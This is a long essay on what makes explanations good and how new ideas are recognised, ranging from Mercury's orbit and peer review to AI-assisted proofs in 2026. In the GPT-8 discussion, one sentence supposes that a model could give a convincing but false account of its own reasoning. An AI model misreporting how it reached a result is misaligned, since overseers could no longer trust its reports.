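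Ayonrinde and Jaburi do offer a formula, in a paper about explaining how neural networks work. They count an explanation E as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. In other words, every small edit to the explanation makes it fit worse or makes it more complicated without a good enough improvement in fit.

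Hall's law shows a serious problem with the formula. Once Hall sets the exponent to 2.00000016, changing the last digit makes the law fit Mercury's orbit worse, and returning to 2 loses the fit altogether. The law is therefore at a local maximum, so the formula counts it as hard to vary. Yet Hall could easily have chosen another exponent if the measured excess had been different. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's informal description handles this better because it depends on whether people could easily modify the explanation to fit new data that contradict it. A formula for that would have to compare how well an explanation could fit data that nobody has observed.

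*From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on what a scientific explanation is, but there is growing agreement that good ones identify stable, reusable structure. This idea is similar to reach but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

Another objection is that the result depends on how people word a theory. Physicists test theories of gravity using a general framework with adjustable numbers, including β and γ. Mercury's advance is then 43 arcseconds multiplied by (2 + 2γ − β)/3. In general relativity both numbers equal 1, and raising β to about 1.35 would have given Le Verrier's 38 arcseconds. Written this way, Einstein's theory looks as adjustable as Hall's.

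β and γ are used to compare different theories. General relativity fixes both at 1, and any other value requires a different account of how mass curves spacetime. Physicists have proposed some, and measurements have tested them severely. Ni reports a value for γ of 1.000021 ± 0.000023 from radio signals to the Cassini spacecraft. So the wording of a theory matters less if we ask why each number has its value. Answering that requires an understanding of the theory, and counting symbols isn't enough.

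How hard an explanation is to vary also depends on what else people know. Explaining the seasons by the Earth's tilt is hard to vary for us partly because we know how heat and spinning bodies behave. An ancient Greek who already believed, for other reasons, that Demeter governed the harvest might have found her role in the myth less arbitrary than Deutsch does. Deutsch could reply that those other beliefs were just as easy to vary. He would probably be right, but then people have to judge an explanation together with the knowledge it depends on.

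### Would simplicity or probability do the same work?

"Hard to vary" differs from Occam's razor, the rule that the simpler of two explanations is better, though some readers of Deutsch treat them as the same. A theory with fewer adjustable numbers is often harder to vary, but simplicity has other meanings too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in a theory, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that can generate it. Hall's law adds no entities and changes only one number in a short formula, so it is simpler than general relativity on at least the first two measures. "A wizard did it", one of Deutsch's favourite examples of a bad explanation, has an even shorter description.

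Bayesian model comparison is a stronger rival. It compares how probable each theory made the data before being tuned to fit them. A theory that could have fitted many results spreads its probability among them, so it gives less to the one that occurred. Jefferys and Berger applied this to Mercury's orbit, using Poor's own figures from 1921. The measured excess was 41.6 arcseconds, with a standard error of about 2, and Einstein's prediction was 42.9. For an adjustable version of Newton's theory, they assumed that possible values of the excess were centred on zero with a spread of 50 arcseconds, because a much larger effect would have shown up in the orbits of other planets.

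The measurement had a probability density of about 0.16 on Einstein's theory and 0.0056 on the adjustable Newtonian one, so it favoured Einstein's theory by 28.6 to 1. Changing the spread of the distribution can't bring that ratio below 27, and the ratio is at least 15 for any distribution that is symmetrical about zero and falls away on both sides.

Costa gets a far larger ratio, more than 10^17 to 1, by including the failed searches for Vulcan. Its size depends mostly on his treating the searches as a measurement of Vulcan's effect on Mercury, with a result of zero and an error of 5 arcseconds. With an error of 10 arcseconds, the same calculation would give about two million to 1. Both ratios overwhelmingly favour Einstein, but their exact size means little because it is so sensitive to the assumed error.

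The method also explains why adding Neptune wasn't cheating. In a formula that Costa takes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, the data favour an extra planet over mere errors of measurement by a factor of

(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp(λz² / (2(1 + λ)))

Here z measures how closely the deviations match the pattern the planet would cause, and λ reflects how much freedom the hypothesis has to fit them. The first part penalizes that freedom. If we set λ = 100 for illustration, a weak match of z = 2 gives a factor of about 0.7, so the data count slightly against the planet. A strong match of z = 10 gives a factor of about 3 × 10^20.

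Deutsch is unconvinced that theories should be judged by their probability. He told Carroll that the theory that planets move on epicycles (circles upon circles) must be more probable than the theory that they move on ellipses, because an ellipse is one kind of epicycle. Astronomers who wanted the most probable theory should then have kept epicycles. His logic is correct, but it doesn't refute Jefferys and Berger, who treat the theories as rivals and compare how well each predicted the data, a test on which vague theories do badly.

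A better objection concerns rivals that have nothing to adjust. The bare rule that Mercury's perihelion advances by 42.98 arcseconds per century fits the data as well as general relativity does. A Bayesian will answer that somebody chose 42.98 after seeing the measurements, and that this is one of countless similar rules with other numbers, each of which deserves only a tiny prior probability. This is a good answer, but it amounts to saying that the number could easily have been different and that the rule doesn't explain why it isn't. To give general relativity a higher prior, the Bayesian has to know that its 43 arcseconds follow from an account of gravity. Model comparison can therefore quantify a judgement about how freely a theory can vary, but people have to make that judgement first.

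### How sharp is the line?

If being hard to vary is a matter of degree, the difference between a new explanation and a variant might be too. Neptune's mass and orbit were less adjustable than Vulcan's, and the tilt of the Earth's axis would be adjustable if nobody had measured it. General relativity is also somewhat adjustable, because its equations allow an extra term, the cosmological constant, whose effect on Mercury is far too small to notice. Cosmologists adopted it after observations of distant supernovae in 1998 and set its value to fit the data, as Hall did with his exponent. The result is a variant of general relativity, because mass and energy still curve spacetime.

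Some theories are partly new and partly variants of old ones. For example, physicists have proposed theories that keep curved spacetime but add another field that also affects gravity. Comparing what exists according to each theory doesn't always settle whether the later one is new, but it still helps show which parts of the old account have survived and which have gone.

Some cases are borderline, but others are clear. Hall and Einstein arrived at the same 43 arcseconds, and Hall's law is much closer to Newton's in formula, vocabulary and predictions for everyday objects. The important difference is that only Einstein gave a new answer to the question of why planets stay near the Sun. Deutsch thinks that even this answer must be false, because general relativity conflicts with quantum theory. Physicists have tried to resolve this conflict for most of a century, but no small change to either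 theory has worked.

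## Why a valid new idea is hard to recognise

An astronomer in 1860 could have seen that the Vulcan hypothesis, which explained Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, was easy to vary. That was a reason to doubt the hypothesis, but it didn't help anyone recognise the right explanation, which nobody had thought of yet.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something without knowing what it is and, if he happens to find it, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which nobody needs to inquire into what he already knows, and nobody can inquire into what he doesn't know, because he wouldn't know what to look for. He answers that the soul learned everything before birth and only has to be reminded. This resembles Fodor's claim that nobody can learn a concept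 they don't already have.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought Meno's paradox has no answer if people know only what they can state. As Simpson (2026) explains in *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno*, Polanyi argued that scientists constantly search for solutions without fully knowing what they seek, so they must have some knowledge they can't put into words. Bradie replied in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* that one can easily escape the paradox without this tacit knowledge.

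The owner of the damp ceiling can search for the cause without knowing what it is, because she can describe it as something that acts on cold mornings and has nothing to do with rain, just as the police can look for whoever left a fingerprint. But a fingerprint belongs to one person, whereas a cracked pipe fits the owner's description about as well as condensation does. Her description lets her search, but it doesn't answer Meno's question about how she will know the right answer.

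### No criterion of truth

Popper argues that someone with a new idea can never know for certain that it is true. In *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, he says that we have no criterion of truth, meaning no test that reliably picks out true theories. He still thinks theories are true or false, depending on whether they agree with the facts. He quotes the Greek poet Xenophanes, who wrote that even a man who happened to utter the final truth would not know it.

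A false theory can be clear and coherent, though philosophers have proposed both qualities as marks of truth. Popper thinks incoherence and confusion are more useful as signs of error, because a theory that contradicts itself can't be true and a confused one may well contain a mistake. He therefore asks how we can hope to find errors instead of how we recognise truth.

He also denies that a theory's origin can establish that it is true. If you doubt a newspaper report that the Prime Minister is returning to London early, you ring a friend in the Prime Minister's office rather than trace the report back through editors and telephone calls to an eyewitness. Similarly, neither the familiar parts of a theory nor the reputation of its author shows whether it is true.

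Errors can be hard to recognise too, and Popper says only that we may recognise them "if we are lucky". When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the mistake could have been in Newton's law, but it turned out to be in the list of known planets, which was missing Neptune.

Deutsch agrees with Popper and adds that there is no criterion of probable truth either. He also thinks that a judge needs the ability to think. In the Turing test, a judge converses with a program and tries to tell whether it is a person. Deutsch argues that nobody can automate this judge without first knowing how to write a program that thinks. He makes a similar argument about dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. If you gave a program a list of acceptable explanations of dark matter, none of its correct answers would be new, because you would have had to create them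 all to write the list.

A program can compare a proposed explanation with the data without understanding either, and this eliminates many bad ideas. But the story that Demeter banishes heat to the other hemisphere also agrees with the data. To see what is wrong with it, a judge has to notice how easily someone could have told a different story, which means thinking of alternatives. That is the ability Deutsch has in mind, although a judge may need much less of it than the person who had the idea.

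### One good idea in ten thousand

Even an accurate judge can accept far more bad ideas than good ones when good ideas are rare. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time about good and bad ideas alike. Out of a million ideas, 100 are good, and the judge accepts 95 of them. The judge also accepts 5 per cent of the 999,900 bad ones, which is 49,995, so only about 0.2 per cent of the accepted ideas are good.

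Further criticism helps a great deal if the critics are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Each criticism that an idea survives then multiplies the odds that it is valid by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

| Criticisms survived | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 90 | 2,500 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 86 | 125 | 41% |
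| 4 | 81 | 6 | 93% |

The cost is that four critics between them reject 19 of the 100 good ideas.

Better candidates reduce the need for criticism. If one candidate in 100 were good, 78 per cent of those approved by two critics would be good. A more demanding test also helps. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of where Le Verrier had predicted. If Le Verrier's reasoning had been worthless and an unknown planet had been somewhere along the zodiac, the chance of its being that close would have been about one in 180. Passing that test was much stronger evidence than one favourable verdict from a judge who is right 95 per cent of the time.

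### Critics who share a mistake

The figures in the table hold only if the critics' mistakes are independent. Suppose 1 per cent of the bad ideas contain an error that every critic overlooks, perhaps because they all learned it from the same textbook. Each critic can still be right 95 per cent of the time, but 9,999 bad ideas get past all of them. After four critics, less than 1 per cent of the surviving ideas are good, instead of 93 per cent. A fifth critic would reject a few more of the good ideas but none of those 9,999 bad ones.

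Real critics have usually had similar training, lack the same undiscovered facts, and often know what other critics have said. They may also rely on the same signs of quality. An analysis presented at the Peer Review Congress covered 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* from 2015 to 2019. Success was strongly associated with the prestige of the authors' institutions and the size of their teams. This doesn't show that the editors and reviewers were wrong, since prestigious institutions may produce better work. But if two reviewers are both impressed by a famous university, their agreement is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it seems.

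Critics can also disagree widely and still share a bias. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports that editors of the same journal agreed only modestly when they separately screened the same submissions, mainly because they differed on subjective criteria such as novelty. Averaging many opinions would reduce this disagreement, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all the editors shared.

The owner of the damp ceiling would do better with different kinds of criticism. She can ask her family to shower elsewhere, feel whether the pipe is wet, and check the loft for other sources of moisture. Each of these could mislead her, but probably for a different reason.

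### How experts score novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run within a real grant competition. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was judging it.

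A librarian assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. After adjustment for the evaluator, the topic, the author's record and several features of the text, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The penalty applied mainly to the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, a slight increase raised the score.

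The size of the penalty depends heavily on those adjustments. Without them, it was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. The adjusted figure also comes from only 689 of the scores, because the researchers lacked full information about authors from outside the host university. New pairs of keywords, like new pairs of cited journals, don't show that a proposal contains a new explanation.

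Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average. If most departures from established work fail, it is often reasonable to give a very unusual proposal a low score. But if every evaluator reasons this way, the rare good proposal gets a low score from all of them, and asking more evaluators won't help.

A second result is firmer because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more faults. Ranking the proposals by their closest experts' scores would have moved them by an average of about 32 places. The difference between experts and outsiders is therefore systematic, not just a matter of reliability, and the choice of judges can decide which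 ideas get money.

### Papers that journals turned down

The sociologist Kyle Siler and his colleagues Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. Some journal eventually published 808 of them. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers (abstract included in *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows*, Phys.org, 2014).

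The three journals accepted only 62 manuscripts in all. If they had chosen 62 of the 808 at random, they would still have missed all 14 about one time in three. The result therefore gives little reason to think that the editors were hostile to the best work, but it also gives no sign that they could identify it. Some of the 14 may have suited a specialist journal better, and highly cited papers often describe a useful method rather than a new explanation.

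The editors and reviewers generally judged well. Manuscripts with better reviews later received more citations, and those that editors rejected outright received fewer than those they sent for review. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a similar finding in economics, where even among papers that leading journals had rejected, those with better reviews later received more citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts received on average only 40.3 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them. Referees can evidently tell ordinary good work from poor work, but they may be right on average and still be bad at spotting the few papers that matter most.

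### Recognition that comes late

Citations are also a judgement, made by other scientists over many years, and they come slowly for papers that cite new pairs of journals. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) give figures for this delay in a summary of *Bias against novelty in science*. Of the 1,056,936 papers they studied, only 11 per cent cited any new pairs. They called a paper highly novel if its score for such pairs was in the top 1 per cent of its field.

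Highly novel papers had 40 per cent higher odds of becoming one of the most cited 1 per cent over 14 years than comparable papers with no new pairs. But in the first three years they were less likely to be among the most cited. They moved ahead from the fourth year, while moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do so. Highly novel papers also tended to appear in less prominent journals, and to become highly cited in other fields but not necessarily in their own.

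Even over 14 years, the advantage of novelty is small in absolute terms. If an ordinary paper has a 1 per cent chance of such success, a highly novel one has about a 1.4 per cent chance, so almost all highly novel papers still fall short.

### Scores before and after the work

Most studies of referees can't compare the referees' verdict on an idea with what happened when someone tried it. Si and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for research ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Earlier studies had found that, in some settings, experts judged ideas from a large language model to be more novel than ideas from human experts. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a model, and reviewers then scored the results.

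*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the proposal and the finished work:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored 6.00 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. After the projects were carried out, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, though this difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers have to speculate about whether an idea will work until there are results to look at.

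Trying an idea doesn't make it any older, so the novelty ratings presumably fell because the reviewers saw more clearly what the idea amounted to once someone had worked out its details. If so, judging whether an idea is new can depend on trying it, even though that judgement seems to require only knowledge of earlier work.

AI models have improved a great deal since this experiment, so the scores are a poor guide to how their ideas would do now. The more lasting result is that experts who read only the proposals preferred ideas that turned out no better, and that their error favoured one source of ideas over the other. Replacing the experts with language models may introduce different errors. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by models put too much emphasis on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

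### Wegener and the moving continents

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He knew that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, but he had stronger evidence from fossils, rocks and glaciers. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile, are found only in southern Africa and South America. Rock formations that stop at one coast continue on the other. Ancient glaciers left scratches and debris in places that are now hot, including parts of India and Africa. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges and lines of print both match.

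Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener pointed out that gravity measurements suggested continents are made of lighter rock floating on denser rock, so a land bridge could not sink.

Wegener's critics also had good reasons to doubt him. He suggested that the continents moved because of tidal forces and a weak force from the Earth's spin that pushes them away from the poles. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too small, and argued that continents could not plough through the solid rock of the ocean floor. Wegener also relied on faulty measurements that showed Greenland moving away from Europe by many metres a year, when the true rate is a few centimetres at most.

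Jeffreys was right about the forces and right that continents don't plough through the ocean floor. But the critics were wrong to infer from this that the continents hadn't moved. Geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on their cause, and they could have accepted drift in the same way. Many instead kept believing in sunken land bridges, which conflicted with what they knew about floating continents. At a symposium in New York in 1926, one critic repeated the remark that believing Wegener would mean forgetting the last 70 years of geology and starting again, which was a reason to demand strong evidence but not evidence that he was wrong.

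The many objections to drift were also less independent than they looked. Geologists who repeated that Wegener had no adequate force often relied on the same calculations. These showed that the forces he proposed would not work, but couldn't rule out forces that nobody had considered. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could move the continents, though he had little direct evidence for them.

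Wegener died in 1930, and most geologists did not accept continental drift until the 1960s. By then, measurements of the sea floor's magnetism had shown that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Continents and the ocean floor around them move together on large plates.

Wegener's proposal was partly right and partly wrong. His claim that the continents had been joined was hard to vary, because the same arrangement had to match the coasts, fossils, rocks and traces of ice. His account of what pushed them apart was easy to vary, because he could swap one force for another without changing the rest of the proposal. A critic in 1926 could have accepted that the continents had moved and rejected his explanation of what moved them, but few did, because people tend to accept or reject a proposal as a whole.

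### Checking a proof and judging a theorem

Mathematics comes closest to having what Popper said we lack. A proof is valid if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by accepted rules, and a computer can check this line by line if someone writes the proof in a suitable formal language. The program doesn't need to understand the theorem or be able to find the proof. So mathematicians can now trust very long proofs, including some from AI systems, that few people could check by hand.

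Finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in a letter to Leonhard Euler, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. We can test 28 by subtracting each prime in turn until what remains is also prime. Subtracting 2 and 3 leaves 26 and 25, which are not prime, but subtracting 5 leaves 23, which is. ThatsMaths' *Goldbach's Conjecture and Goldbach's Variation* (2022) notes that an even number for which this procedure failed with every smaller prime would disprove the conjecture. So anyone could check a proposed counterexample mechanically, but nobody knows where to look for one or whether one exists.

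Computers have found no counterexample up to 4 × 10^18. Explaining Science (2019, updated November 2026) points out that this doesn't prove the conjecture, because a larger number might break the rule. A scientific theory that has passed every test so far is also unproven. A mathematician can hope for a proof that covers every case, but a scientist can't prove that the next observation will agree with a theory.

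A program can check whether a proof is valid, but no program can check in the same way whether the theorem matters. A computer could prove millions of statements like 28 = 5 + 23, which are valid but of no interest. A proof checker could have confirmed the theorems that Saccheri derived by denying Euclid's assumption about parallels, but it couldn't have shown that they were worth more than the proof of that assumption he was looking for. Lobachevsky saw their value, yet his work received little attention until after his death.

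An idea's importance also depends on what other people later do with it. Curved geometries became much more important when Einstein used them to explain gravity, which no mathematician in Lobachevsky's time could have known. A scientific explanation is harder to judge than a theorem because there is no mechanical test of whether it is true, and its judges also can't yet see how much else it will explain.

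### Is recognition part of having the idea?

Poincaré thought a mathematician's main work was choosing the useful combinations. Sutton treats evaluation as a separate step, which another person or a fixed test can carry out. Deutsch describes creative criticism as alternating with creative conjecture, so he does not treat recognition as a final stage or a lesser task.

Much of this disagreement comes from using "recognition" for two achievements. One is seeing that an idea would solve a problem. There is no conjecture until someone sees this. If the owner of the damp ceiling thinks about her iced water while looking at the patch, but doesn't see that the same process could be wetting the pipe, she has no explanation for the patch. Similarly, Saccheri had the theorems but didn't see that they made up a geometry.

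The other achievement is to find out whether the proposed solution is right, which other people can do, sometimes decades later. Popper thinks it is highly desirable but not indispensable for thinkers to criticise their own theories, since others may do it for them. The geologists who confirmed that continents move had to be creative, but their discoveries didn't make Wegener's 1912 proposal any more creative.

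Recognising an idea is usually easier than having it. When the biologist Thomas Huxley first understood natural selection, he thought, "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!" This is consistent with Deutsch's claim about judges, because Huxley had to understand the explanation to see how good it was. But it shows that the ability needed to follow an explanation may not be enough to produce it. Huxley also had a great advantage over Darwin, who had to pick the idea out from all the others that had occurred to him.

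Deutsch expects that we would recognise a program that thinks like a person if we saw one, but says that this partial ability won't help anyone write it. He is right if the judge can recognise only the finished program, because nearly every attempt would then look equally hopeless. But a judge who can tell that one failure is closer than another can guide the search. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program found proofs this way when it could build on earlier theorems. For a new explanation, it is hard to know which failures are close. In 1926 most geologists thought the theory of continental drift was hopeless, although it was very close: it was right that the continents had moved but wrong about the forces that moved them.

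## What discoveries made by AI systems show

Discoveries made by AI systems are a useful test of the four accounts of creativity, because a system's developers chose its training text and can record the steps it takes. Historians can seldom list everything a human discoverer had read, or count the ideas that failed first. In 2026, AI systems made some major discoveries in mathematics.

Deutsch finds language models useful but thinks they are nothing like a general intelligence. He told The Spectator that AI researchers are nowhere near building one, and that existing large language models "are not the way to achieve it".

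### Would solving quantum gravity count?

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum theory. The model could also explain how it had done this, including which problems it had thought about and why it chose that one, but it would still look like a language model producing output. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Deutsch agreed that this would be enough to show that the model was a true AGI.

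According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch cares about the story because he thinks nobody can test for general intelligence the way one tests software. In his view, we know from people's histories that they have it, and human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

By agreeing, Deutsch accepted that a language model could in principle qualify, so he objects to what present models do, not to what they are made of. The story is the weak part of the test because a model, like a physicist, can write a convincing account of why it picked a problem even if the account is false. Anyone applying the test would have to compare the story with a record of what the system did.

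### AlphaEvolve, step by step

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs, in 2025. It is a very clear case of variation with selection because different parts do the varying and the judging. The user supplies a program that solves a problem badly and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores solutions. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other programs that did well.
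2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code.
3. AlphaEvolve makes the changes and runs the new program.
4. The evaluator scores the result.
5. Promising programs go into the database for use in later prompts.

The language model generates candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the database retains them, as Campbell's theory requires. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Google DeepMind also tested a version that always went back to the first program instead of building on later ones, and it did worse, so retention mattered.

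The language model had learned from a great deal of human code, so the variation was far from blind. People also chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can't decide that saving multiplications is the wrong goal, and Deutsch made the same complaint about the walking robots.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. Each point well inside a large grid has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 3² + 4² and 5² + 0². It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If you pick a distance that arises in many such ways and shrink the grid until that distance is one unit, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give many more: for any fixed ε above zero, the number of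 pairs would stay below n^(1 + ε) once n was large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. We can treat a grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these numbers with a series of larger and larger number systems. A system of size f gives points in a space made of f planes, and the proof projects a set of them onto just one plane. The result has at most A^f points and at least ½B^f pairs one unit apart. A and B stay the same as f grows, and B is larger than A. A set of n points therefore has at least

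½ n^(log B / log A)

such pairs, and the exponent is a fixed number greater than 1. In the simplified version it is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, which is a ridiculously small excess, but the conjecture allowed none.

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Mathematicians had known for decades how to build infinite towers of suitable number systems, and coding theorists had used them. The main novelty was to let the number system grow while keeping the primes used in the construction fixed. Will Sawin, who wrote the *Remarks* with eight other mathematicians, explains why this was easy to miss. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system and keep it fixed. Every choice gives Erdős's bound again, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample, had thought of letting the systems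 grow, but he found it "very scary" because such calculations are hard to follow and often fail.

OpenAI gave the model the problem. Arul Shankar, who read the record of the model's reasoning, reports that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through a vast range of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. At one point it wrote that the enormous size of the number systems might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

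Timothy Gowers was relieved that the result was a disproof. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints experts would need to reconstruct it. For this disproof, the hints would include looking for a counterexample and trying number systems of increasing size, and he guesses that the whole set would be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would need many more hints, because it depended on several surprising ideas. Gowers's method comes closer than counting new combinations to measuring how far an idea is from what people already know, though he calls his estimates wild speculation.

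Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one. But nobody had a reason to, since most people thought Erdős was right. If she is right, the hardest part for humans was deciding what to try.

### A map that goes three to one

You can't reverse the squaring of a number, because 3 and −3 both give 9. The curve y = x² turns around where its slope is zero. If a polynomial in one variable has a constant, nonzero slope, its graph is a straight line, so you can always reverse it. The Jacobian conjecture extends this to polynomial maps in several variables, with a quantity called the Jacobian determinant in place of the slope.

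In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the post. The counterexample turns the three numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

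The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, why brute force would almost certainly have failed to find the counterexample. About 1,300 coefficients of the Jacobian determinant must vanish at once, but three polynomials of the counterexample's degree in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

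Other people have since explained the map, and Tao retells their explanation in simpler terms. It is based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. You can get (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) in three ways, because any of the three factors could be the linear one, so the product alone doesn't tell you which two polynomials were multiplied. But if you already know which root came from the linear polynomial, you can still identify it after a small change to the product, because the roots move only slightly. With a suitable rule for scaling the two polynomials, the multiplication is reversible locally but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs. The remaining step is to reduce the number of variables to three. Tao shows by calculation that this works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

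The ingredients are old, and some are school algebra. A mathematician who had only the formulas would have known that the conjecture was false but not why. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain of this in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They could explain which terms appear in the formulas but not the terms' coefficients. The formulas also don't show whether Claude had found the geometric idea first.

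### A code that nobody had seen

Suppose that everyone at a party must wear one of ten colours, and each rule links two guests, so that one guest's colour determines the other's. If the rules connect everyone, you can easily check whether all of them can be satisfied together by picking a colour for one guest, following the rules, and trying the other nine colours if that fails. The Unique Games Conjecture is roughly that, when there are enough colours, it is as hard as any problem in the large class called NP to distinguish parties where nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from parties where hardly any can.

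In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof as one of 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the proof spread.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this field often use a code, a redundant way of writing an answer so that a few spot checks will expose a bad one. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" that is neither of the two familiar ones, the long code and the short code. She suspected a more natural code might also work. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it. A computer has checked the proof, but Aaronson reported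 the day after the release that apparently no human had understood it.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) sorts the devices in 38 of the problem groups into new ones, new combinations and small refinements. It counts a device as new if the search found no precedent, "even though its parts are classical". It rates the Unique Games device as new, though the proof also applies an existing theorem unchanged. These grades are provisional because they come from AI readings and incomplete searches of the literature.

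Xie has also used a lemma from another of OpenAI's proofs, about circuits three layers deep, to get a result for circuits of any fixed depth. In Deutsch's terms, that lemma had some reach. None of the 38 groups contained a new theory on the scale of those that reorganise whole fields.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 primes below a million. A standard formula gives 78,628, which is 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his account.

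The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, you build a polynomial that is zero many times at each of them, as (t − 2)³ is zero three times at t = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each solution accounts for m of these zeros, there can be at most D/m solutions.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude got the same effect by chaining together theta lifts, a known technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and steered the work to the right analogy. Claude proposed making the chain about √X links long for primes up to X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He says Claude "far outpaced me near the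 finish line".

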